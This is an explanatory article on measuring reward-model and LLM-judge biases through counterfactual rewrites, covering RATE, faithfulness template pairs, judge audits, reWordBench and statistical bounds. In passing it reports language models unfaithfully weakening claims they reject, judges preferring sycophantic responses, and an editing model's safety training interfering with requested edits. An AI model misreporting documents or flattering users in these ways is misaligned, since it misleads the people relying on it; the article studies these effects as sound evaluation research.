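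Another experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is and should hardly be affected by length. Samples of roughly 9,000 film reviews were drawn so that the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among the positive ones and fell to zero among the negative ones. As this imbalance grew, so did the effect of length estimated by the group comparison. The single rewrite was much more accurate, though its estimate drifted slightly downwards, and the double rewrite's estimate again stayed close to zero.

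These results are good evidence that the correction works for attributes that a language model can easily switch on and off, such as an initial vowel or a review's length. Neither experiment tests an attribute that is hard to restore.

### The smaller effect of length

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, three leading reward models of the time. The developers of OffsetBias had trained it to resist several biases, including one towards long responses. Group comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of group comparisons. By their estimates, OffsetBias had reduced length bias less than it first appeared, and may have started to penalise complexity.

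In one of the printed samples, an answer about the history of video games, typed mostly without capital letters, scored 0.117 with ArmoRM. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and its shortened version of that scored 0.147. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length, which compares the original with the longer version, is 0.038. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is 0.007. Across the eight randomly chosen answers in that set, the single-rewrite estimate averages 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but in these cases most of the apparent reward for length came from GPT-4o's other changes.

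The double rewrite may also understate the effect of length. In one sample, the original answer lists the advantages of solid-state drives in a few words each. The final version, which should be short again, still explains that such drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. The comparison is then between a long text and a slightly shorter one, so their scores would differ less even if the reward model strongly favoured length.

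*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still describes reward models as often giving high scores to long responses regardless of how helpful they are. In RM-Bench, reward models often preferred a wrong answer with more detail and better formatting to a correct answer without them, so the bias can't be dismissed entirely. But the elaborate answers in RM-Bench added content as well as length. According to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, so part of the correlation between length and score reflects better content. A rewriter that lengthens an answer must add something, and the measured effect of length depends on what it adds.

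### The two assumptions behind the correction

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. They divide the features of a response into the target attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and the features $\xi$ that it might change, such as spelling.

The first assumption is that the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter may alter $\xi$ at random, but it must draw the new value from the same distribution whether it is adding or removing the attribute. One of the printed samples shows how this can hold even when the rewriter gets its task badly wrong. The original response asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. Prompted to make it more positive, GPT-4o answered the question instead, and when it reversed the sentiment it still gave an answer. Because both rewrites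 explain the term, the difference between their scores does not include the effect of answering rather than asking for clarification.

The second assumption is that the off-target features add to the score without interacting with anything else:

$$R(X,Y) = R_{W,Z}(X,W,Z) + R_\xi(X,\xi)$$

Under this assumption a typo costs the same number of points in a positive review as in a negative one. Writing $\xi'$ for the off-target features after one rewrite and $\xi''$ for those after two, the expected difference for a response that starts with the attribute is

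$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_\xi(x,\xi'')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R_\xi(x,\xi')\big]$$

The first assumption makes the last two terms equal, so they cancel and leave the treatment effect. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions to prove that imperfect rewrites can work, and do not claim that every rewriter and reward model meets them.

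If only the second assumption fails, the double rewrite still measures a well-defined effect. Suppose a wrong date lowers the score by 0.3 points in a carelessly written email and by 0.7 in a polished one. Both rewrites are polished, so the method gives an estimate of 0.7. This is correct for emails in GPT-4o's style but more than twice the effect for the careless emails in the dataset.

The first assumption also rules out changes that accumulate, which is easy to overlook. A rewriter can correct a typo only once, but it could make a text a little smoother every time. If each pass adds $d$ points to the score and the true effect is $\tau$, then

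$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = (\tau + 2d) - d = \tau + d, \qquad \widehat{\text{ATU}} = (\tau + d) - 2d = \tau - d$$

The errors cancel in the average treatment effect (ATE) if half of the responses originally have the attribute, but not in a test that only damages good responses.

### Errors and omissions that a rewriter cannot undo

Reber and colleagues did not apply the method to inserted errors, deleted facts or privacy leaks, so what follows is an analysis of whether its assumptions hold in those cases, not a report of results.

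A factual error can be hard to reverse. A rewriter can easily change 1987 to 1887, but it can change it back only if the right year is in the prompt or was learned in training. Otherwise it may leave the error, substitute another wrong year or drop the date. The double rewrite then compares two faulty texts, so the measured effect is small even if the scorer is very sensitive to errors. If the true effect is 0.7 and the rewriter restores the right year in 60% of cases and leaves an error in the rest, the estimate falls to about 0.42. A tester can avoid this by putting the right year in the instruction.

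A rewriter may be unable to restore a deleted fact from the text alone. A knowledgeable rewriter might add a deleted warning about alcohol back to an answer about a painkiller, but it could not restore a patient's drug allergy to a clinical note without seeing the transcript.

Changing the order of the edits can solve part of the problem. If the tester starts with responses that lack the fact, the rewriter can add it from a supplied source and then delete it. For a factual error, the tester can start with a wrong answer, supply the correction, and then have the rewriter restore the original error. This order estimates the ATU instead of the ATT, so it measures how much poor responses gain from improvement, not how much good ones lose from damage.

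Other off-target changes depend on the direction of the edit, regardless of how the tester orders the steps. Adding a disclosure to an email lengthens it and removing one shortens it, so the two rewrites always differ in length as well as in privacy. The tester can avoid this by replacing a sentence with one of equal length, as in the earlier example of the colleague's nine years with the firm.

A rewriter may also fail to write the bad version as instructed. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often alter claims they have been trained to reject, even when asked only to report what a document says. Each model received pairs of documents that differed only in whether they contained a claim the model accepts or one it rejects. When asked to reproduce the document's conclusion nearly word for word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so faithfully 45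 percentage points less often for the rejected claims. The gap was 9 points for GPT-4o, the model that Reber and colleagues used as a rewriter. In summaries, one common alteration was to weaken the claim, such as by changing "confirmed" to "claims".

Reproducing a claim differs from editing a response, but a similar tendency in a rewriter would break the first assumption, because the harmful or false version would be hedged and the sound version would not. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that reward models can score hedged correct answers below confident wrong ones. A reward model that penalises hedging could therefore give the false version a lower score without detecting anything false in it, and the test would count this as sensitivity to accuracy.

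### Template pairs and real answers that disagree

Zahraei and colleagues also tested whether the reward model behind Tulu 3, an openly released family of language models, prefers answers that report a document faithfully to answers that alter its claim. The way they built the pairs of answers changed the conclusion.

They filled in fixed templates instead of rewriting responses. For each of the 940 instances in their dataset, they made a faithful and an unfaithful summary, and a faithful and an unfaithful short answer to a question, which gave 1,880 pairs. The templates were meant to keep length, tone and fluency the same within each pair. A positive difference in the table means the faithful response scored higher on average.

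| Content of the document | Pairs | Mean difference | Faithful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual counterfactuals | 104 | −1.06 | 23.1% |
| Mathematics, easier problems | 110 | +0.99 | 84.5% |
| Mathematics, harder problems | 282 | +2.11 | 95.7% |
| Health and safety misinformation | 104 | +0.10 | 50.0% |
| Scientific misinformation | 104 | +0.60 | 68.3% |
| Social bias | 204 | +0.68 | 71.6% |
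| Direct social bias | 360 | +1.07 | 93.9% |
| Political, moral and open scientific questions | 612 | +3.23 | 97.4% |

The reward model scored the faithful response higher in about 85% of all pairs, but the score difference varied greatly with the content. For misinformation and social bias, which the researchers together call safety content, the mean difference was 0.78, about a quarter of the difference for political, moral and open scientific questions. For health misinformation, neither kind of response scored clearly higher.

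The researchers then built pairs from answers that language models had written. An automatic judge had labelled each answer faithful or unfaithful, and both answers in a pair came from the same model. On safety content, the faithful answers now scored lower than the unfaithful ones, by 0.07 points overall and by 0.14 when both answers came from the same training step. Neither difference was statistically significant.

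The researchers also scored real answers that two models wrote at successive stages of preference training, and found stronger results in the same direction. For OLMo-3 7B, the faithful answers on safety content scored lower at all eight stages, by 0.40 to 0.50 points, and every difference was significant. For Tulu-3 8B, they scored lower at all ten stages, by 0.12 to 0.23 points, and four of the differences were significant. The same documents probably recur across stages, so the eighteen results are not independent, but they make it harder to attribute the disagreement to chance.

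Zahraei and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the writing. When a language model departs from a document, it often produces a fluent, well-organised correction, which the reward model scores more highly. The unfaithful templates are cruder and don't get this boost. If the two effects add, good writing would have to raise the score by about 0.85 points to turn a gap of +0.78 into −0.07.

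This explanation fits the figures, but if the unfaithful templates are cruder than their faithful counterparts as well as the real answers, part of the 0.78 also comes from poor writing. The researchers treat the template pairs as their main result because they are better controlled, and decline to claim that the reward model prefers unfaithful answers on safety content. This is reasonable. The template pairs better isolate the effect of faithfulness on the score, although the real answers are better evidence of which responses the reward model would favour among those a model is likely to write.

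*Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes an attribute's natural effect, which includes the effect of everything that usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect, which is the effect of the attribute alone. In the paper's example, optimism nearly always occurs with positive emotion, and it is hard to say what optimism without that emotion would mean, so the paper estimates natural effects. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead estimates isolated effects by averaging over possible variations of the rest of the text. It warns that the result can change significantly with how the researcher represents that text.

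### Attributes that cannot change alone

In the factual counterfactuals, where the reward model preferred the unfaithful response, a faithful response has to repeat a false claim. The low scores may mean that the reward model gives too little weight to faithfulness, or that it rewards truth even when the task calls for faithfulness to the document. A better template could not separate these explanations, because a response cannot both report the document's false claim as written and leave it out.

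Sentiment raises the same problem in the samples that Reber and colleagues print. One response lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do. GPT-4o made it negative by listing what the degree is "unable to" do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the edit. But the negative version makes a different claim and may no longer answer the user's question. The double rewrite cannot remove this difference, because the claim changes whenever the sentiment does.

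An attribute may also not apply to a response. Another response has no clear sentiment because it only asks whether the user wants to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the options became "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases and used only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined.

Harm and discretion are especially difficult to change in isolation because they are properties of the content itself. Unlike correcting a spelling mistake, making an indiscreet email discreet requires changing what it says, which will also change its relevance, warmth or detail. Advice that endangers a neighbour can likewise be made safe only by recommending a different action.

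The wording of the edit instruction therefore partly defines what the test measures. Reber and colleagues note that asking for a more helpful response produces different rewrites from also asking for additional relevant information. They cite the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, who has argued that ambiguous interventions are a general problem in causal research. To test discretion, a tester might ask the rewriter to remove the diagnosis, to mention only what the clients need to know, or to sound more reserved. The first instruction could leave "medical leave" in the email, the second would remove it, and the third might change only the tone. Each instruction produces its own treatment effect, and there is no special reason to call any one of them the effect of discretion.

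### A narrower claim from a precise edit

The ambiguity matters less if the tester makes a narrower claim. In the earlier example, a program can swap the colleague's nine years with the firm for her diagnosis without changing any other word, so the test doesn't need a second rewrite to cancel off-target changes. The average fall in score over many emails to clients then measures how much the reward model penalizes disclosing the diagnosis instead of the harmless detail. This average gives little evidence about how the model treats disclosures of salaries, home addresses or an illness that the reader could guess from a hint, but it does not depend on anyone's definition of discretion.

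Few attributes allow edits as exact as this. For the others, the tester can confine the rewriter to the relevant passage. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks whether an attribute applies to a response and finds the passage that shows it, then has a language model add or remove the attribute there. Two models rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it makes the intended change and preserves the rest. One of them also wrote the rewrites and may be lenient, so the other model's ratings are the more useful check.

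Human checks, like the students' review of every edit in the FBI benchmark, help most with the target attribute, since a reader can usually tell whether an email now reveals a diagnosis. Reber and colleagues found that reading samples was less effective for detecting off-target changes, such as small shifts in grammar or tone, and that the scores of double rewrites could reveal these when reading did not. They also acknowledge that counterfactual text has no ground truth, so judgments of its quality are ultimately subjective. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewritten pairs to train a reward model, similarly describes ideal counterfactuals of text as intractable and uses approximations.

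Two testers can publish different figures for the effect of discretion on the same reward model even if neither made a mistake. To find out why, a reader needs the exact wording of both edit instructions and a random sample of the pairs each instruction produced.

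## Control edits and the statistics of score changes

A judge that lowers its score after any edit would pass every sensitivity test, and Llama-3-70B came close to this on FBI when it had a reference answer. Suppose two judges each grade 100 harmful edits and 100 harmless ones, with these invented results.

| Judge | Harmful edits that lowered the score | Harmless edits that lowered the score | Difference |
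|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 76 | 4 |

Judges A and B are equally sensitive to harmful edits, but a drop in A's score is stronger evidence that an edit was harmful. The chance that it was harmful is 80 in 90, or 89%, when A's score drops, and 80 in 156, or 51%, when B's does, which is hardly better than guessing. Reporting only the sensitivity to harmful edits would hide this difference. Control edits are not enough alone either, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 passes all of them and detects no harmful edits.

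### Declaring the expected verdict in advance

A tester who sees the scores first can often find a reason to call an edit harmless. Two tools from 2026 prevent this by setting the expected result before the judge runs.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench for auditing judges. Every type of edit is either invariant or directional, the same division as in CheckList. Swapping the order of two answers is invariant, while adding a requirement to the question that the answer does not meet is directional and should lower the score. The edits can also change the judge's prompt or rubric. For judges that choose between two answers, the workbench uses only invariant edits, because an answer can become worse and still be the better of the two.

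Some edits, such as swaps, are valid by construction. When a language model writes the edit, a separate model checks that the edit does what its type requires, and rejected edits never reach the judge. The tool also grades every unedited item several times to measure how much the verdict varies when the item stays the same.

The table gives results for three judges on edits written by the model Kimi K3. In MT-Bench, the judge scores a conversation from 1 to 10, and in GSM8K, it passes or fails an answer to a math problem.

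| Collection and judge | Verdict changed with no edit | Verdict changed by a harmless edit | Harmful edits detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

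On MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B is the steadiest judge but also misses the most, so it behaves somewhat like a judge that gives every answer a 7. On GSM8K, it is the least steady and again misses the most, although it judged 91% of the unedited answers correctly.

For MT-Bench, readers cannot simply subtract one of the last two columns from the other, because the two count score changes differently. In the DeepSeek audit that Hassell and colleagues describe in detail, a one-point change after a harmless edit counted as no change, but any drop after a harmful edit counted as a detection. Under these rules, a judge that took one point off every edited answer would be marked correct on every harmless and harmful edit.

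The detection rate also depends on which model writes the edits. When Hassell and colleagues replaced Kimi K3 with Qwen 3.8 Max as the editor, the rate of score changes after harmless edits moved by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but the detection rate moved by 7.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna on GSM8K, the detection rate fell from 54.9% to 41.1%. An overall detection rate can also hide complete failure on one type of edit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected more than two thirds of the harmful edits to MT-Bench items but none of the format violations among them.

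The other tool, the RAND Corporation's *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), combines edits that should reverse the verdict with changes of layout, wording and length that should not affect it. GPT-4o mini edited the text answers and Gemini 3 Pro checked the edits. Human reviewers, who could accept, correct or reject each edit, accepted these without corrections. But they had to correct 14 of 16 records of AI agents' actions that a model had edited so that the agent broke a rule, partly because the model's safety training interfered with the editing.

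Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded about ten items per test and were scored on the share of verdicts that matched the expected one. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes, but their control, a set of unedited duplicates, weakens this conclusion. On PERSUADE, a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6, the average was between 35% and 53% after layout changes and 37.5% for duplicates, so layout can hardly have caused most of the errors. HarmBench, where the judge decides whether a response is harmful, fits the conclusion better, with 50% to 62% after layout changes and 68% for duplicates. On FORTRESS, which covers misuse and public safety, paraphrases disturbed judges more than layout changes did, with 58% after paraphrases, 73% to 83% after layout changes and 83% for duplicates. Edits that should have reversed the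 verdict did so only half the time.

### Asking readers whether the edit matters

Some edits have no obvious label. Turning a paragraph into a list, for example, may help one reader and annoy another. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used human votes to label edits to five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user and echoing the user's language. GPT-4o produced 100 pairs for each attribute by the double rewrite, and three people voted on every pair. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs, which concern research on language processing, and crowd workers judged the rest. Removing ties and split votes left 85 to 98 pairs per attribute.

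Let $y_i$ be the plainer response, $y_i'$ the version with more of the attribute, and $h_i$ equal to 1 if most people preferred $y_i'$ and 0 if not. The two measures are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i') > r(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i') > r(x_i,y_i)\big] - h_i\Big|$$

Skew is how often the model scores the altered response higher, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A high skew is not a fault if people share the preference. Four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset had an average miscalibration of 39.4% across the five attributes. They scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs,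 while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models disagreed with the majority in more than half of the pairs for both jargon and vagueness.

Miscalibration is easier to interpret beside the figure that chance would give. If a model prefers the altered version at rate $s$ and people at rate $h$, and the two choices are otherwise unrelated, they disagree at a rate of

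$$s(1-h) + h(1-s)$$

For structure this is about 19%, so the 12.6% is due more to a shared preference for lists than to agreement about which answers should use them. For jargon it is about 49%, and the observed rate was no better, so the models' choices did little or nothing to predict which technical answers people would like.

The majority human vote on a single pair is also clearly weak evidence for length and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement index that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people flipping coins would average 75% on this index, while the length pairs reached 71.9% and the sycophancy pairs 74.1%. The comparison is inexact because voters could also declare a tie. The overall preference rates are more dependable. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more agreeable response in roughly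 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly divided.

Off-target changes remain possible despite the double rewrite. In the study's printed example for vagueness, the vague answer is organized under headings and the specific one is in prose, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for headings.

### Reward models under edits that keep the meaning

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) make the same kind of edit to the preferred and the rejected response, and sometimes to the prompt, and check whether the reward model still ranks the two responses correctly. This avoids the question of whether an edit deserves a lower score, because any loss of quality from an edit such as adding quotation marks applies equally to both responses.

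The benchmark applies 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench. Some follow a template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases or speech recognition errors, and a few apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, and all of them became less accurate, in some cases falling below chance. The scoring model with the best accuracy on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

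In every mathematics pair in one benchmark, the correct solution gave its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under a heading. When researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A model could have got many of the original pairs right by recognizing the box.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to resist such changes. Besides predicting the human rating $s$, it had to give similar scores to a response $y$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, by minimizing

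$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

A model that gave every response the same score would satisfy the second term perfectly, so the first term is needed to keep the scores informative. The weight $\alpha$ was 10. The table shows accuracy before and after the transformations.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
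| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The benefit extended to transformations absent from the model's training data. The average drop in accuracy they caused fell from 15.9 points to 8.3 in the chat part, and from 21.9 to 16.6 in the reasoning part. But the drop was smaller partly because the steadier model was less accurate before the transformations, and on safety it was less accurate even after them. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or picked responses for further training, a language-model judge preferred the steadier model's results in up to 59% of cases.

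Newer reward models still have several of these faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. To isolate the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems with a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of 184, and a padded version of the correct answer of 477. A model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model built on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer models preferred it less often, which suggests that their developers had overcorrected. A test for only a preference for long answers would have missed this fault.

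An expression of doubt is a harder case, since a plain correct answer is arguably better than a hedged one. Fein and colleagues therefore specify an order instead of equality:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five models usually preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. The order of the answer options also affected every model.

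Agreement with the user was the hardest bias to reduce. The researchers kept only questions that a model could answer correctly without help, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The highest rate among the four newer models was 58%. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activations reduced the effects of length, hedging and position in many cases, but it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

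### Scores for single steps of reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution, not just the finished response. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models on mathematics with four edits that preserve the reasoning and four that should spoil it. Scores run from 0 to 1. For a whole solution, the Skywork model uses the score of the last step, and the Qwen model uses the score of the lowest-scoring step. The table gives the mean change in score.

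| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

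The harmless edits barely changed either model's scores, so the larger drops are not a reaction to editing in general. The drops are uneven, however. The Skywork model lowered its score by an average of only 0.15 points for an unfounded assumption, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so many of the flawed solutions lost almost nothing. The study's table and text disagree about unrelated questions. The table shows the Qwen model reacting more strongly, but the text describes that model as largely missing the mismatch and the Skywork model as reliable, so neither ranking is safe to use.

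The checks on these edits introduce bias. GPT-4o verified every pair, but Tiwari and colleagues inspected by hand only those whose score had changed by more than 0.5. A harmless edit that caused a large drop was therefore checked twice and was more likely to be discarded. A supposedly harmful edit that did no real damage would change the score only slightly, so it would not be inspected by hand. Discarding the first kind of edit makes the models look steadier than they are, and keeping the second makes them look less sensitive. Inspecting a random sample of pairs instead would avoid both biases.

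### Drops in confidence that reverse no preference

Most of these studies count reversed preferences, which misses smaller damage. Suppose that a reward model's scores imply a 90% chance that the better response wins, and that a harmless edit cuts this to 60%. The ranking survives, but the model has lost most of its ability to tell the two apart. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure the drop itself. For each pair they use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the confidence $M_i$ in the better response before the edit and $M_i'$ after it, and take the difference $\Delta_i = M_i - M_i'$. Two statistics follow from the mean $\bar\Delta$ and the standard deviation $s_\Delta$:

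$$d = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}} = d\sqrt{N}$$

The effect size $d$ measures the mean drop relative to its variation between pairs, and $t$ also depends on the number of pairs. With a mean drop of 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.25 and 100 pairs, $d$ is 0.2 and $t$ is 2.

Zang and colleagues use a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce such a $t$. If the edit had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. They therefore flip the signs at random $B$ times, recalculate $t$ each time, and count how many of the recalculated values are at least as large as the original. If this count is $c$, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

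Using differences makes each pair its own control, so variation between easy and hard pairs does not add noise to the result. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that extra training had cut miscalibration on length by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a cut of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Their formula treats the verdicts before and after training as two separate samples, although both sets are for the same pairs. A paired calculation might well have been more precise.

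An effect size should be reported with the mean score change, because a drop too small to matter can still produce a large $d$ if it is consistent. An average drop of one percentage point with a standard deviation of half a point gives a $d$ of 2, while an average drop of ten points with a standard deviation of fifty gives 0.2.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a model with no weakness has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

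One audit tested 26 reward models with ten types of edit on the chat part of RM-Bench. According to its results table, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, replacing words with synonyms did so for 20, and lengthening the responses did so for only four. The first two are doubtful as control edits, because a reply in a language other than the user's is usually worse and a synonym can change a fact. If an edit makes both responses poor, a model may be right to be less confident that one is better.

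The test also detects only drops in confidence. The confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B rose when the responses became longer ($d = -0.38$) or more structured ($d = -0.49$). The audit does not count these increases as a weakness, although they are considerable and the edits should not have affected the model's confidence.

Zang and colleagues then trained two language models against each of ten of the reward models, one in ordinary conditions and one with similar edits added to the prompts and responses. The more vulnerable the reward model had been in the audit, the worse the language model trained with edits did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They had chosen five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, which tends to produce a stronger correlation than random selection. The training also used the kinds of edit the audit covered, so the result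 does not extend to other faults.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a reward model lowers its score correctly on all 100 harmful edits in a test. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is $p$ and the edits are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has shrunk to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

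If a judge makes no errors on 100 edits, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3%. With ten edits, the bound is about 26%. In the Judge Reliability Harness, one judge matched the expected verdict on all ten items of a layout test in FORTRESS, which is still consistent with an error rate of one in four.

The bound applies only to edits drawn in the same way from the same kinds of response. A test with a hundred wrong dates in client emails gives no bound for leaked diagnoses, or for wrong dates in medical notes. Even a failure rate below 3% could mean many bad responses in a large system.

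Test results may not be independent, because testers often make several edits to one response. Dev and colleagues ran up to eight tests on the same ten items to save money. Ten edits of one email share its subject, style and length. If the reward model overrates the email because of its warm tone, or cannot follow its subject, it may fail on all ten. It may also pass on all ten because the email is simple. The later edits then add less information than edits of new emails would.

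A standard approximation from survey sampling shows how much less. With $m$ edits per response and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of edits to the same response, $n$ edits are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table applies this to 100 edits made from ten responses, with no failures.

| Correlation within a response | Equivalent independent edits | Approximate upper bound |
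|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 36 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If no edits fail, the tester cannot estimate the correlation and so cannot tell which row applies. The cautious choice is to count responses instead of edits. Making one edit to each of 100 responses gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate than making 100 edits to fewer responses, though several edits to one response are still useful for comparing attributes on the same text. Edits written by a single language model also share that model's tendencies, and using a different editor can move the detection rate by several points, as the change from Kimi K3 to Qwen 3.8 Max showed.

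## Searching for attributes that nobody listed

Every test described so far starts with an attribute the tester has already named. A suite of edits for accuracy, length and privacy cannot show how a reward model treats a promise the company cannot keep, unless someone thinks to write an edit for it. Several research groups have therefore tried to automate the search for attributes. Their methods differ mainly in where they get candidate attributes, and that source limits what each search can find.

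### Working through a supplied list

The simplest way to find candidate attributes is to list them beforehand. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) used 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and verbosity. They took some from earlier studies and obtained others by prompting language models. The 19 features in SEAL were also listed beforehand.

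The contrastive explanation method tests which changes would reverse a reward model's preference between two responses. GPT-4o first identifies the words relevant to an attribute. It then makes the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute, or the lower-scoring one better, and the reward model compares the rewrite with the other original response. In the paper's example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. Making the preferred response's advice vaguer lowers its score, but the model still prefers it. Adding a suggestion to copy from a friend lowers the score enough to reverse the preference.

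On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the method could reverse the preference by editing either response in 69% of pairs. When GPT-4o wrote 15 rewrites without the list, the figure was 22%. The difference can't be attributed to the list alone, because only the listed edits came with an instruction to push each response against the original preference.

Counting reversals again misses score changes that leave the ranking intact, so a tester who suspects indifference should look at the score change itself.

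In one example, the better response declines to give out information about a phone number and the worse one tries to identify its owner. Two small reward models preferred the better response, but one reversed its preference when GPT-4o made that response less appropriate, relevant, assertive, informative or sensitive. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this model's preference was based on manner and helpfulness, and that it had not detected the privacy concern. This reading is tentative because it rests on a single example and the model did react to the edit for sensitivity. Still, the example shows how testing a supplied list of attributes can reveal that a model prefers the right response for the wrong reasons.

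### Explaining the scores of real responses

One way to search without a fixed list is to ask a language model to explain scores the reward model has already given. *RewardExplainer* trains a small model to do this. The explainer reads a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response to the same prompt and proposes behaviours that might explain the difference in score. Another model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

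The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then trains on its own explanations, using those that passed both edits as good examples and the others as bad ones. The table shows how three methods performed on 300 new pairs scored by the reward model FsfairX, with three explanations for each pair.

| Source of the explanation | Adding it raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Both | Predicted which response scored higher |
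|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations, from the fixed list | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Trained explainer (Qwen3-4B) | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

On two other reward models, the best trained explainers passed both edits in 41% and 45% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if edits moved the score up or down at random. The fixed list did worse than random even on single edits, probably because other failures also counted, such as attributes that did not distinguish the two responses.

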